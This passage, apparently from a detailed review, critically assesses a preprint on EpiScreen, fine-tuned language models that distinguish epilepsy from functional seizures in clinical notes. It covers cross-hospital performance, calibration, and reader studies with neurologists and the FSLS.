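| EpiScreen (Llama) | 0.889 | 83.1% | 0.974 | 93.6% |
| EpiScreen (Med42) | 0.891 | 83.2% | 0.976 | 96.5% |

All four versions of EpiScreen ranked patients better than every other method at both hospitals. In Boston, they ordered about 89 of every 100 pairs of patients correctly, compared with 77 for ClinicalBERT. The gap was smaller in Minnesota, where ClinicalBERT reached 96.

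Fine-tuning raised the average AUC from 0.784 to 0.887 in Boston and from 0.882 to 0.984 in Minnesota, an absolute gain of about 0.10 at each hospital. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues report "average absolute AUC gains" of 13.2% and 11.6%, but these percentages are relative gains, so the improvement is smaller than their wording suggests. It is still large for a model trained on a few thousand notes.

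The choice of open model made little difference in Boston, where the four AUCs differed by less than 0.01 and each had a 95% confidence interval about 0.05 wide. In Minnesota, the two smaller models did better than the two larger ones, and the intervals for Qwen (0.989 to 0.995) and Llama (0.966 to 0.981) don't overlap. The team calculated these intervals by redrawing the test patients at random 1,000 times, so they account for chance in the selection of test patients but not in training. Med42's specialisation in medicine gave it no clear advantage at either hospital.

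The Boston results look less impressive when measured by accuracy. EpiScreen was right for 82.5% to 83.5% of patients there, only six or seven percentage points above the baseline of labeling every patient as having epilepsy. With Qwen, it made about 114 errors in 690 patients, compared with 160 for the baseline. The improvement was far bigger in Minnesota, where the same method made about 67 errors and the baseline would have made 434.

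Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek's accuracy exactly matched the baseline at both hospitals, 76.8% in Boston and 78.7% in Minnesota, probably because it labelled all or nearly all patients as epileptic. Its AUC of 0.848 in Minnesota shows that its scores still separated the two conditions fairly well.

### Patients from the other hospital

A hospital that adopts EpiScreen would probably want to use a model someone else trained, so the cross-hospital test is more relevant. The AUCs in the preprint's abstract, "up to" 0.875 for Boston and 0.980 for Minnesota, come from this harder test, though each is the best result among four models.

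| Method | Trained in Minnesota, tested in Boston: AUC | Accuracy | Trained in Boston, tested in Minnesota: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone epileptic | 0.500 | 76.8% | 0.500 | 78.7% |
| FSLS (rebuilt) | 0.498 | 23.2% | 0.485 | 56.8% |
| BERT | 0.699 | 50.4% | 0.701 | 76.0% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.749 | 61.6% | 0.788 | 80.6% |
| EpiScreen (Qwen) | 0.867 | 74.0% | 0.979 | 91.8% |
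| EpiScreen (DeepSeek) | 0.875 | 70.0% | 0.966 | 91.0% |
| EpiScreen (Llama) | 0.829 | 77.0% | 0.978 | 89.4% |
| EpiScreen (Med42) | 0.850 | 73.4% | 0.980 | 91.7% |

EpiScreen's ranking held up very well when the model was tested at a different hospital from the one where it was trained. Zhou and colleagues understate this by reporting that Qwen's AUC fell by 12.6%, from 0.992 to 0.867. The first number comes from Minnesota patients and the second from Boston patients, so the drop combines the effect of moving the model with the difficulty of the new patients. It is fairer to compare models trained at different hospitals on the same patients. On Boston patients, Qwen scored 0.887 after training in Boston and 0.867 after training in Minnesota, a loss of 0.02. Llama had the largest loss, at 0.06. On Minnesota patients, the Boston-trained versions of Llama and Med42 scored very slightly higher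 than the Minnesota-trained ones, despite learning from only a third as many patients.

The older methods did much worse. ClinicalBERT's AUC on Minnesota patients fell from 0.960 to 0.788 when it was trained on Boston records, and the rebuilt FSLS did no better than guessing, whichever hospital's records it was trained on. EpiScreen's average lead over ClinicalBERT was therefore much larger on Minnesota patients than in the same-hospital test (0.19 compared with 0.02). On Boston patients it was slightly smaller (0.11 compared with 0.12). The preprint's improvements of 14.2% for Boston and 24.2% for Minnesota over "established comparative models" are relative gains over ClinicalBERT. For Minnesota, Zhou and colleagues give an average AUC of 0.979, but that is Qwen's score alone. The average of all four models is 0.976, which makes the relative gain 23.8%.

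Both hospitals are large American centres. The team acknowledges that EpiScreen might perform differently in community hospitals or in other countries, where doctors write notes in other ways.

### Why the Minnesota records were easier

The Boston-trained models scored 0.966 to 0.980 in Minnesota but only 0.882 to 0.891 on new patients from Boston. This needs explaining, because models usually perform worse at another hospital.

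The difference between the hospitals must lie in the records or the diagnoses attached to them, not in better training from Minnesota, because these models had no training there. The strongest evidence is that the models without fine-tuning, which had not learned from either hospital's diagnoses, also did better in Minnesota, with an average AUC of 0.882 against 0.784 in Boston. Every other method in the same-hospital test did better there as well.

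The Minnesota records may have been easier to sort because the patients were clearer cases. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide to reporting medical prediction research, a model's performance can vary between sites because they treat different kinds of patients. Minnesota's doctors may also have recorded more useful details, even though their notes are about 230 words shorter on average.

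More accurate reference diagnoses would also help, but labelling errors probably don't explain the whole gap. Suppose a perfect model ranked the Boston patients, and some of those labelled with epilepsy really had functional seizures. The model would rank these patients among the others with functional seizures, so about half of its comparisons between the two groups would count as wrong. If 10% of the epilepsy labels were wrong, the AUC would be 0.95. Mislabelling alone would lower it to 0.89 only if about 22% of the epilepsy labels were wrong, or roughly 117 of 530. That seems too many, because the team had checked the main diagnoses against discharge summaries.

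The less welcome possibility is that more traces of the doctors' conclusions remained in the Minnesota notes after editing. The FSLS result makes this a little more plausible. Its AUC of 0.944 in Minnesota is remarkably high for a score that uses a limited set of facts about a patient, and when trained on the same Minnesota patients and tested in Boston, it did no better than chance (0.498). The score may have relied on something in the Minnesota records that had little to do with the seizures. But the team may also have had trouble extracting the same facts from both hospitals' notes, which would cause the same drop. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

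### Good ranking with a badly placed cut-off

The preprint's weakest result is the accuracy of the models transferred from Minnesota to Boston. Their AUCs of 0.829 to 0.875 are good, but they classified only 70.0% to 77.0% of patients correctly. Llama roughly matched the 76.8% accuracy of labelling every patient as having epilepsy, and the other three models did worse.

AUC and accuracy can disagree like this because only accuracy depends on the cut-off. In an invented example, four patients with epilepsy at one hospital get epilepsy scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one patient with functional seizures gets 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 labels all five correctly. At a second hospital, where doctors describe seizures more cautiously, five similar patients get 0.65, 0.48, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.1. Every patient with epilepsy still scores higher than the one with functional seizures, so the AUC is 1,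 but the cut-off of 0.5 now mislabels three of the four patients with epilepsy. Accuracy drops to 40%, while labelling every patient as having epilepsy would have given 80%. A cut-off of 0.25 would label all five correctly again.

EpiScreen presumably gives whichever label has the higher probability, which amounts to a cut-off of 50%. We can also tell from the accuracy figures which way the cut-off was wrong. A model can do worse than the always-epilepsy baseline only if most of the patients it labels as functional really have epilepsy, because each of those mistakes replaces an answer the baseline got right. In Boston, this must have been true of the transferred Qwen, DeepSeek and Med42 models. They ranked patients well, so they probably gave the functional label too freely. The rebuilt FSLS seems to have given that label to everyone, since its accuracy of 23.2% equals the share of Boston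 patients with functional seizures.

Most of the Boston-trained models' mistakes in Minnesota went the other way, with functional seizures labelled as epilepsy. Both kinds of error would follow if Minnesota notes generally produced higher epilepsy scores than Boston notes about similar patients, because Minnesota would then need a higher cut-off than Boston. It's unclear what in the notes would cause the difference in scores.

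Such a shift often comes from a change in how common the condition is. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung damage after radiotherapy. Its AUC was about the same in new patients (0.708 before, 0.718 after), but its predicted risks were too high because fewer of them developed the condition. This can't be the main cause of EpiScreen's shift, because the two hospitals have nearly the same mix of epilepsy and functional seizures. At a clinic with a different mix, EpiScreen would have this problem in addition to the existing shift.

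*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging a medical model's ranking and calibration separately, since poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few. It adds that calibration matters less when researchers test a model on the population it was trained on. This fits EpiScreen, whose cut-off worked reasonably well on records from the hospital that supplied its training data but failed on records from Boston.

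The simplest remedy is to choose a new cut-off at each hospital. *TRUST* (2026) tested a breast-cancer screening model on images from a new source. It left the model unchanged, used 20% of the new cases to set the cut-off, and measured performance on the other 80%. Doing the same in Boston would mean setting the cut-off with about 138 test patients, only 32 of them with functional seizures, so the cut-off would be somewhat uncertain.

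Another remedy is Platt scaling, which adjusts the probabilities themselves. In EpiScreen's case, let *s* be the raw score for epilepsy minus the raw score for functional seizures. The adjusted probability is

probability of epilepsy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

where *a* moves all the scores up or down and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. Someone chooses the two numbers that best fit a sample of patients with known diagnoses. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the formula gives EpiScreen's original probability. If a Boston patient had *s* = −0.8, that would be 31%, and the label would be "PNES". If the local sample showed that scores ran too low and *a* should be 1.5, the probability would become 67% and the label "Epilepsy". As long as *b* is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUC.

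*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) applied this adjustment to a model that looks for a weakly pumping heart in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In an external test of 4,092 patients, the model's average predicted risk was 28.4%, but only 8.7% had the condition. Platt scaling lowered the average to 8.6% and left the AUC at 0.878. But the researchers moved the cut-off along with the scores, so the model flagged the same patients as before. To correct EpiScreen's labels, a hospital would have to adjust the probabilities and keep the cut-off at 50%. It would also need to base the adjustment on its own patients, because EpiScreen's error seems to come from the change of hospital. The heart researchers could use patients from their original data because their error came from the way they had trained the model.

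A better cut-off could raise the transferred Qwen model's accuracy in Boston by ten points, to about 84%, which is about the same as that of the model trained there. This is a rough estimate based on the transferred model's AUC of 0.867, and it assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that both curves are equally wide. The preprint reports no accuracy after recalibration, but the team could easily calculate it from the scores it already has.

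The hardest part of bringing EpiScreen to a new hospital is finding enough patients with reliable diagnoses, especially of functional seizures. This would be most difficult at hospitals with the least access to video-EEG. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* studied a similar problem with a different prediction tool at an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. It suggests that data augmentation, which enlarges a small local sample, can help.

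### Which patients EpiScreen mislabelled

Zhou and colleagues give only some of the counts of false negatives (epilepsy labelled as functional seizures) and false positives (functional seizures labelled as epilepsy). Most of the missing counts can be calculated from the accuracy figures. In Boston, for example, Qwen's accuracy of 83.5% means about 114 errors in 690 patients. The preprint gives 49 false negatives, which leaves about 65 false positives. The table marks counts calculated this way with "about". All the models in the table were trained on Boston notes.

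| Test patients | Method | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: 530 with epilepsy, 160 with functional seizures | FSLS (rebuilt) | 177 | about 60 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 93 | about 73 |
| | EpiScreen (Qwen) | 49 | about 65 |
| Minnesota: 1,602 with epilepsy, 434 with functional seizures | ClinicalBERT | about 89 | 306 |
| | EpiScreen (Qwen) | about 22 | 145 |
| | EpiScreen (Llama) | 10 | 206 |

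The preprint's text gives 145 and 206 as the false positives of "the two base models" in Minnesota. The 206 must be Llama's, because its accuracy of 89.4% means about 216 errors, of which 10 were false negatives.

In Boston, Qwen found 91% of the patients with epilepsy but only about 59% of those with functional seizures. ClinicalBERT mislabelled about 73 of the 160 patients with functional seizures, and EpiScreen mislabelled only eight fewer. Almost all of the gain came from finding more epilepsy. Compared with the rebuilt FSLS, EpiScreen missed 128 fewer patients with epilepsy but mislabelled about as many with functional seizures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that EpiScreen reduced both kinds of error. It did in Minnesota, but in Boston it barely reduced the number of patients with functional seizures who were mislabelled.

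A functional label from EpiScreen was also far less reliable in Boston. Qwen gave that label to about 144 patients there, and 49 of them (a third) had epilepsy. In Minnesota, Qwen gave it to 311 patients, of whom about 22 (7%) had epilepsy. Llama gave it to 238 patients in Minnesota, of whom 10 (4%) had epilepsy.

Llama classified 89.4% of patients in Minnesota correctly and missed almost no epilepsy, but it labelled nearly half of the patients with functional seizures as epileptic. Qwen mislabelled a third of them. Doctors already tend to misdiagnose these patients. The models' AUCs of 0.979 and 0.978 suggest that a higher cut-off would identify many more of them but miss a few more epilepsy patients. Whether to raise the cut-off depends on how harmful each mistake is.

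The preprint's figures for the Boston-trained FSLS in Minnesota are inconsistent. It lists 573 false negatives and 360 false positives, a total of 933 errors, which would give an accuracy of about 54%. But it reports an accuracy of 56.8%, which would mean about 880 errors. The score was no better than guessing at either accuracy.

### Less training data, fewer functional cases and smaller models

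Zhou and colleagues also changed the training in three ways to see what EpiScreen's performance depends on. They trained all of these versions on Boston notes and tested them on records from both hospitals.

The researchers first reduced the training set, in steps, to 5% of its original size, or about 121 patients, of whom 28 had functional seizures. With that few patients, a 70-billion-parameter version of Qwen still reached an AUC of 0.806 in Boston and 0.924 in Minnesota. ClinicalBERT, trained on all 2,400 or so patients, reached 0.769 and 0.788. Performance rose with more data and then levelled off, so collecting more notes of the same kind would probably add little. Much of EpiScreen's ability also seems to come from what the open models had learned before fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen scored 0.789 in Boston and 0.900 in Minnesota with no fine-tuning, not far below the results with 121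 patients.

The next test varied the ratio of epilepsy to functional seizure cases in the training data. The team kept the total at about 1,120 patients, twice the number of functional cases originally available for training, and tried ratios of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 to 1. Performance stayed fairly stable at 5 to 1 and declined gradually beyond that. The hospitals' own ratios were between 3 and 4 to 1, within the range where performance was fairly stable.

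But the design doesn't show whether the imbalance itself made the models worse. With the total fixed, a higher ratio also meant fewer functional cases to learn from: about 560 at 1 to 1, 187 at 5 to 1, and 53 at 20 to 1. That shortage alone may explain the decline. The team also left the test patients unchanged, so the results don't show how the models would perform at a clinic with an unusual mix of patients.

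The team also fine-tuned six sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and performance fell steadily at both hospitals as the models got smaller. They suggest using at least 32 billion parameters as a compromise between accuracy and cost. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a hospital could run it on a single good graphics processor. Size matters less when comparing different families of models. In the same-hospital test in Minnesota, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 32 billion parameters ranked patients better than Llama and Med42, which have 70 billion.

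## Neurologists' accuracy with and without EpiScreen

A hospital would use EpiScreen to advise doctors, who would still make the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which neurologists diagnosed patients from their notes, with and without EpiScreen.

### Two pairs of doctors and 300 patients

The team drew 300 cases at random from the Boston test set, keeping the same mix of the two conditions, which gave about 230 patients with epilepsy and 70 with functional seizures. Two pairs of doctors took part. One pair were neurology residents, who are still training, and the other were senior neurologists with more than ten years' experience. Each pair agreed on a single answer for each patient and could look things up on the internet, as they would at work.

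With EpiScreen's help, the doctors also saw its diagnosis and its integrated-gradients scores, which pointed them to the sentences that had influenced it most.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, out of 300 | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone epileptic | about 230 | about 77% | 0 | about 70 |
| Residents alone | 238 | 79.3% | 36 | 26 |
| Residents with EpiScreen | 264 | 88.0% | 14 | 22 |
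| Senior neurologists alone | 245 | 81.7% | 18 | 37 |
| Senior neurologists with EpiScreen | 268 | 89.3% | 13 | 19 |

Some of these counts come from the accuracy figures, by the same subtraction as for the full test set.

EpiScreen alone diagnosed 243 patients correctly (81.0%), about as many as either pair did without help. This is slightly below the 82.5% to 83.5% accuracy of the Boston-trained models on the full test set, but a sample of 300 could easily differ by that much by chance. Both pairs did clearly better with EpiScreen than they or EpiScreen did alone, and each made 42% fewer errors. The residents with EpiScreen diagnosed 19 more patients correctly than the senior neurologists did without it.

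In the preprint's abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that neurologists with EpiScreen outperformed "unaided experts by up to 10.9%". That figure is the relative gain for residents, who correctly diagnosed 238 of 300 patients without EpiScreen and 264 with it, an absolute gain of 8.7 percentage points. Senior neurologists correctly diagnosed 23 more patients with EpiScreen, a gain of just under 8 percentage points, or 9.4% in relative terms.

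### Residents and senior neurologists made opposite mistakes

Without EpiScreen, the two pairs had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. The percentages in the next table are approximate because they are based on assumed counts of exactly 230 patients with epilepsy and 70 with functional seizures.

| | Epilepsy recognised | Functional seizures recognised | Patients labelled "functional" who had epilepsy |
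|---|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 194 of 230 (84%) | 44 of 70 (63%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Residents with EpiScreen | 216 of 230 (94%) | 48 of 70 (69%) | 14 of 62 (23%) |
| Senior neurologists alone | 212 of 230 (92%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Senior neurologists with EpiScreen | 217 of 230 (94%) | 51 of 70 (73%) | 13 of 64 (20%) |

The residents diagnosed functional seizures too readily, and nearly half of the patients they gave that diagnosis had epilepsy. The senior neurologists were more reluctant to make the diagnosis and missed more than half of the patients with functional seizures. They may have been cautious because missing epilepsy can be dangerous, or because epilepsy is much more common. There were only two senior neurologists, so their reluctance could also be personal habit.

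EpiScreen mostly helped each pair with its own weakness. With EpiScreen, the residents correctly diagnosed 26 more patients, 22 of whom had epilepsy, and the senior neurologists correctly diagnosed 23 more, 18 of whom had functional seizures. The senior neurologists' improvement matters more for EpiScreen's purpose, because patients with unrecognised functional seizures spend years on the wrong drugs. Even with help, the senior neurologists missed about one in four patients with functional seizures, and the residents missed nearly one in three.

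Without EpiScreen, the residents got only 8 more patients right than they would have by diagnosing epilepsy every time, and the senior neurologists got 15 more. But diagnosing epilepsy every time would have missed every patient with functional seizures, and the residents recognised 44 of them.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, gives a fairer comparison. It is the accuracy one would expect if the two conditions were equally common and the doctors' recognition rates stayed the same. A doctor who diagnosed everyone with epilepsy would score 50%. With EpiScreen, the residents' balanced accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the senior neurologists' from 70% to 84%. By this measure, the residents did better than the senior neurologists without EpiScreen, but the senior neurologists gained nearly twice as much from using it.

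### How a doctor and a model can beat both

Two advisers who are each right about 80% of the time can reach nearly 90% accuracy together if they tend to make different mistakes.

In an invented example, a doctor and a model each diagnose 100 patients with either epilepsy or functional seizures, and each gets 20 wrong. If they get the same 20 wrong, they always agree, and the doctor learns nothing from the model. If they share only 8 errors, each also makes 12 that the other doesn't, so they disagree about 24 patients, and one of them is right each time. A doctor who settled these disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 12 wrong, which with the 8 shared errors makes about 20, no better than before. A doctor who settled 18 of the 24 correctly would make 6 + 8 = 14 errors and be right for 86% of patients.

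The team therefore needs different errors and some ability to tell who is right. We can estimate the second from the published results. The residents alone made 62 errors and EpiScreen made 57. If they shared none, they disagreed about 119 patients, and to finish with 36 errors the residents had to settle 83 of those disagreements correctly, or 70%. If they shared 20 errors, they disagreed about 79 patients and had to settle 63 correctly, or 80%. More overlap would require a still higher share. For the senior neurologists, the minimum is 71%. (This assumes that the doctors kept their first answer whenever EpiScreen agreed with it.)

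The doctors were quite good at judging when to believe EpiScreen. It was wrong about 57 patients, while the residents who used it were wrong about only 36, so they must have rejected at least 21 of its wrong labels. The senior neurologists must have rejected at least 25. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that seeing the reasons for a prediction lets neurologists question it, although the doctors might have rejected as many wrong labels without the highlighted sentences.

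EpiScreen and neurologists could plausibly make different errors. In Boston, other illnesses and test results were the categories that most influenced EpiScreen's epilepsy predictions, while a neurologist may give more weight to what happened during the seizure. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could make up for the other's failures. Groups of several people and several AI systems were the most accurate. That research also used written cases and no real patients.

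Zhou and colleagues could easily try something similar, since they already have four versions of EpiScreen. They could also test whether a second human opinion works as well as EpiScreen's. The residents and the senior neurologists had opposite weaknesses, and each pair was about as accurate as EpiScreen, so the two pairs might have helped each other as much as EpiScreen helped them. EpiScreen would still be cheaper and easier to consult than two more neurologists.

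### What else could explain the gain

The choice of patients probably doesn't explain the improvement. If each pair judged the same 300 patients with and without help, the important comparison is between corrections (answers that changed from wrong to right) and new mistakes (answers that changed from right to wrong). The residents made 26 more corrections than new mistakes. The evidence would be weakest if as many answers as possible had changed, which would mean 62 corrections and 36 new mistakes. Even then, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The senior neurologists' worst case is 55 corrections and 32 new mistakes, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

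But this calculation covers only chance in the selection of patients. It doesn't show whether other neurologists would benefit as much. Only two pairs of doctors took part, and because each pair gave a joint answer, the experiment effectively had one junior reader and one senior reader. Kerr and colleagues, by contrast, tested an earlier diagnostic score with 163 readers, who saw a median of four cases each. Joint answers also differ from ordinary practice, in which one neurologist usually decides. Two doctors who discuss a case can catch each other's mistakes, so a neurologist working alone might benefit more from EpiScreen, but might also be more easily persuaded by it when it is wrong.

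The order of the readings is a bigger problem. In the preprint's main text, Zhou and colleagues don't mention a time gap between the unaided and assisted readings, or a random order. If the doctors read each case alone first and then again with EpiScreen, some of the improvement may have come from the second look. They might have noticed a sentence they had missed, or looked up an unfamiliar finding in the meantime. Having a pair of doctors read every case twice without EpiScreen would show how much a second look improves accuracy.

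A better design would have each pair read half of the cases with EpiScreen and the other half without it, then switch several weeks later. Another would randomly assign doctors to different kinds of help. Such randomised trials are practical. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used one in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* to study how clinicians and a language model can work together on a diagnosis.

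Fatigue may also have made EpiScreen look more useful. The Boston notes average about 1,200 words, so 300 cases come to roughly 360,000 words, and anyone reading that much will overlook things. Zhou and colleagues think highlighting helps because important details are often scattered across long notes. That seems right, but a neurologist preparing for a single appointment has less to read and may miss less.

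The doctors saw EpiScreen's label and the highlighted sentences together, so we don't know which of them helped. If the sentences accounted for most of the improvement, a hospital could show doctors the sentences and hide the label, which would lower the risk that they follow a wrong label. If the label accounted for most of it, the sentences might add little, or even make a wrong label look better supported than it is. To find out, the team could give some doctors only the label, others only the sentences, and others both.

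The totals also don't show how often doctors abandoned a correct answer because of EpiScreen. The residents' net gain of 26 could mean 26 corrections and no new mistakes, or 40 corrections and 14 new mistakes. The second would be more worrying, because 14 diagnoses would have been right without EpiScreen. Kerr and colleagues found that a wrong score can mislead readers in this way. Zhou and colleagues could settle this by publishing each pair's answers before and after help, along with EpiScreen's label for the same patient.

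### Agreeing with the hospital's diagnoses

Some of the gain could also come from the reference diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues scored the doctors against the Boston hospital's own diagnoses, and EpiScreen had almost certainly learned from diagnoses made at the same hospital. (The versions trained in Minnesota were only 70% to 77% accurate in Boston, well below the 81.0% in this experiment.)

Suppose a neurologist recognises functional seizures in a patient who left hospital with a diagnosis of epilepsy. EpiScreen, which was trained on many such patients, labels the case "Epilepsy". If the neurologist then changes their answer to match, their score goes up even though their first answer was correct.

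This could have inflated the residents' gain in particular, because 22 of their 26 extra correct answers were for patients recorded as having epilepsy. The objection applies less to the senior neurologists' gain, which came mainly from patients the hospital had recorded as having functional seizures. Doctors are less likely to give that diagnosis by default, so it is more likely to be right.

EpiScreen's highlighting could also have directed doctors to traces of the diagnosis left in the notes after editing. If the Boston notes had contained obvious traces, experienced neurologists working without EpiScreen would presumably have spotted them and diagnosed far more than 82% of the patients correctly. But subtler traces could still have helped EpiScreen and, in turn, the doctors using it.

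### From notes to patients

The doctors worked only from notes. In a clinic, a neurologist can also ask the patient how an attack begins, talk to someone who has seen one, and watch a video on a phone. With this extra information, a neurologist should make fewer errors than the unaided pairs did, leaving fewer for EpiScreen to correct. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much EpiScreen would add to a full consultation. The doctors' task was closer to reading a referral and deciding how urgently to order video-EEG.

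The cases also included no patients with both conditions or with neither. If a patient had only fainted, EpiScreen would give a wrong label and highlight sentences to support it, and the experiment did not test how doctors would react.

It also doesn't show what would happen at a hospital that uses a model trained elsewhere. Residents who already overuse the functional label might make more mistakes with a Minnesota-trained model that also overuses it, while the senior neurologists might benefit from being pushed toward that label. Testing the same doctors on the same 300 cases with such a model would be an easy next step.

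### Other studies of doctors working with AI

Improvements like this one are common. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that medical AI can improve doctors' performance, but that a doctor and AI together rarely outperform both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Both EpiScreen pairs did so by a clear margin. Because this is unusual, it would be sensible to repeat the study with more doctors before relying on the size of the gain.

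The same analysis found that doctors benefited more when they saw a case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. This is relevant to how EpiScreen should present its output. However, a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's label and may be harder to mislead.

Junior doctors gained more than senior ones across the 52 studies. With EpiScreen, residents gained slightly more than senior neurologists in correct diagnoses (26 versus 23), but senior neurologists gained more in balanced accuracy. Such differences between measures make studies hard to compare. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

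Doctors can also make an AI system's results worse. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the journal *JAMA*, doctors sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. In 75% of studies on the subject, people were reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, and experts were the most reluctant. The senior neurologists in the EpiScreen experiment showed little sign of this reluctance, since they corrected at least 23 of their own answers.

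The neurologists may have had an easier task than doctors who work with a much better model. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients and a model misdiagnoses 5 others. The model is right in 20 of their 25 disagreements, so the doctor has to settle at least 21 correctly to be more accurate than the model alone, and won't manage that if they reject its advice too often. EpiScreen and the neurologists were about equally accurate, so the neurologists only had to settle slightly more than half of their disagreements correctly to be more accurate than EpiScreen alone.

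## The Functional Seizures Likelihood Score tested on 163 readers

The EpiScreen experiment involved only four doctors, who answered in pairs. In January 2026, Kerr and colleagues published a much larger test of the same idea in *Epilepsia*. Their 163 readers used a far simpler tool, the Functional Seizures Likelihood Score (FSLS), which the EpiScreen team had rebuilt for comparison. Some groups became much more accurate after seeing the score, while others did not improve.

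### Twenty answers and a weighted sum

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the FSLS and first called it the Dissociative Seizures Likelihood Score. In *Objective score from initial interview identifies patients with probable dissociative seizures* (2020), Kerr, Janio and colleagues started with 76 facts about a patient, such as age at the first seizure, other illnesses and movements during an attack. They used logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, then removed the less useful facts until 20 remained. UCLA Health's *Getting help for non-epileptic seizures* describes these as things a neurologist would typically ask anyway, and entering the answers takes less than 30 seconds.

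The calculation has two steps:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

probability of functional seizures = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each x is an answer, each w is its weight, and w₀ is a starting value. The example below applies a shortened version, with invented weights, to an invented patient.

| Fact | Weight | Patient's answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.8 | | −1.80 |
| Female | +0.5 | Yes | +0.50 |
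| Other medical conditions | +0.2 each | 3 | +0.60 |
| Length of seizures | +0.6 × ln(minutes) | 3 minutes | +0.66 |
| Any head injury | −0.5 | Yes | −0.50 |
| The head injury was a concussion | +0.9 | Yes | +0.90 |
| Psychological trauma | +0.4 | No | 0 |
| The trauma included sexual abuse | +0.6 | No | 0 |

The sum is 0.36, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36)), or 59%, so the label would be "functional".

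The two opposite weights for head injury are consistent with *An objective score to identify psychogenic seizures based on age of onset and history* (Kerr, Janio and colleagues, 2018), which found that head injuries in general pointed towards epilepsy but concussions pointed towards functional seizures. A severe injury can damage the brain and cause epilepsy. The link with concussion is harder to explain, but people with functional seizures may be more likely to mention a mild injury.

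The team developed the FSLS from the records of 1,126 patients who had video-EEG between 2006 and April 2015. They trained the model on the 916 who had either epilepsy alone (632) or functional seizures alone (284). The team then interviewed 490 later patients within 48 hours of admission for monitoring. Among the 318 who turned out to have just one of the two conditions, the score classified 77% correctly. At a second centre, the University of Colorado, it classified 81% correctly.

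The 77% is only slightly better than the 76% that would have been right if everyone had been diagnosed with epilepsy, which 241 of those 318 patients had. But the FSLS recognised 84% of the patients with functional seizures, all of whom that baseline would have missed, and 74% of those with epilepsy. (The 2020 paper counts epilepsy as the positive finding, so its "specificity" of 84% is the share of patients with functional seizures whom the score recognised.) However, only half of the patients whom the score labelled as having functional seizures had them.

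The score split patients outside the two categories almost evenly between them. It labelled 53% of patients with both conditions as epileptic, and 47% of those with other seizure-like events, such as fainting.

Most promisingly, the FSLS and doctors made different mistakes. Epilepsy fellows, who are neurologists training to specialise in epilepsy, judged 95 of the same patients. Their agreement with the score was only 21% on Cohen's kappa, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The score identified 24 of the 29 patients with functional seizures, and the fellows identified 20. A clinic that sent everyone flagged by either of them for video-EEG would have caught 28 of the 29. It would also have sent 32 of the 66 patients with epilepsy, which is tolerable when the consequence is a test and not a change of treatment.

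How the score compares with the fellows overall is less clear, because two figures for the fellows' accuracy are hard to reconcile. Kerr and colleagues reported 84% in 2020, but the counts for these 95 patients work out to 66%.

### The reading experiment

For the 2026 study, Kerr and colleagues wrote up 117 of the Los Angeles patients as online cases. They chose the most recent patients first to keep the natural mix of diagnoses. Eighty-five had epilepsy, 26 had functional seizures, four had both, and two had other seizure-like events.

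For each case, a reader first saw the history from the earliest neurologist's notes, without any EEG or brain-imaging results. The reader chose one of the four diagnoses and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The reader then saw the FSLS's most likely diagnosis and its probability, and again chose a diagnosis and rated their certainty. Finally, the reader learned the video-EEG diagnosis.

As with EpiScreen, a second answer might be better simply because the reader has thought for longer. The written history also came from a neurologist's notes, while the team calculated the score from the standardised research interview, which covered topics the neurologist may not have recorded. The score could therefore have given readers new information as well as helping them better weigh what they had already read.

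The readers included 17 epileptologists (neurologists who specialise in epilepsy), 19 general neurologists, 12 neurology trainees, 22 psychiatry and psychology clinicians, and 51 non-clinicians. The other 42 were clinicians from other fields, medical students, EEG technologists, and neurology staff such as nurse practitioners. The 163 readers produced 1,142 readings in total.

Before seeing the score, epileptologists were right in 67% of their readings, mental health clinicians in 52% and non-clinicians in 49%. Since 73% of the cases were purely epileptic, even the epileptologists would have been right more often if they had always answered "epileptic seizures". That strategy would miss every case of functional seizures, but the comparison shows how hard it is to diagnose seizures from a written history. Readers may also have expected more functional cases than there were, because the study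 was about functional seizures.

Readers with neurology training were right in 66% of readings, compared with 53% for other readers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Among readers with neurology training, accuracy did not differ significantly by level of training.

### Which readers gained

Kerr and colleagues then used mixture modelling, a statistical method for grouping people with similar patterns of answers. It produced six groups.

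| Group | Right from history alone | Right after seeing the FSLS | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest performance | 75% | 72% | −3 |
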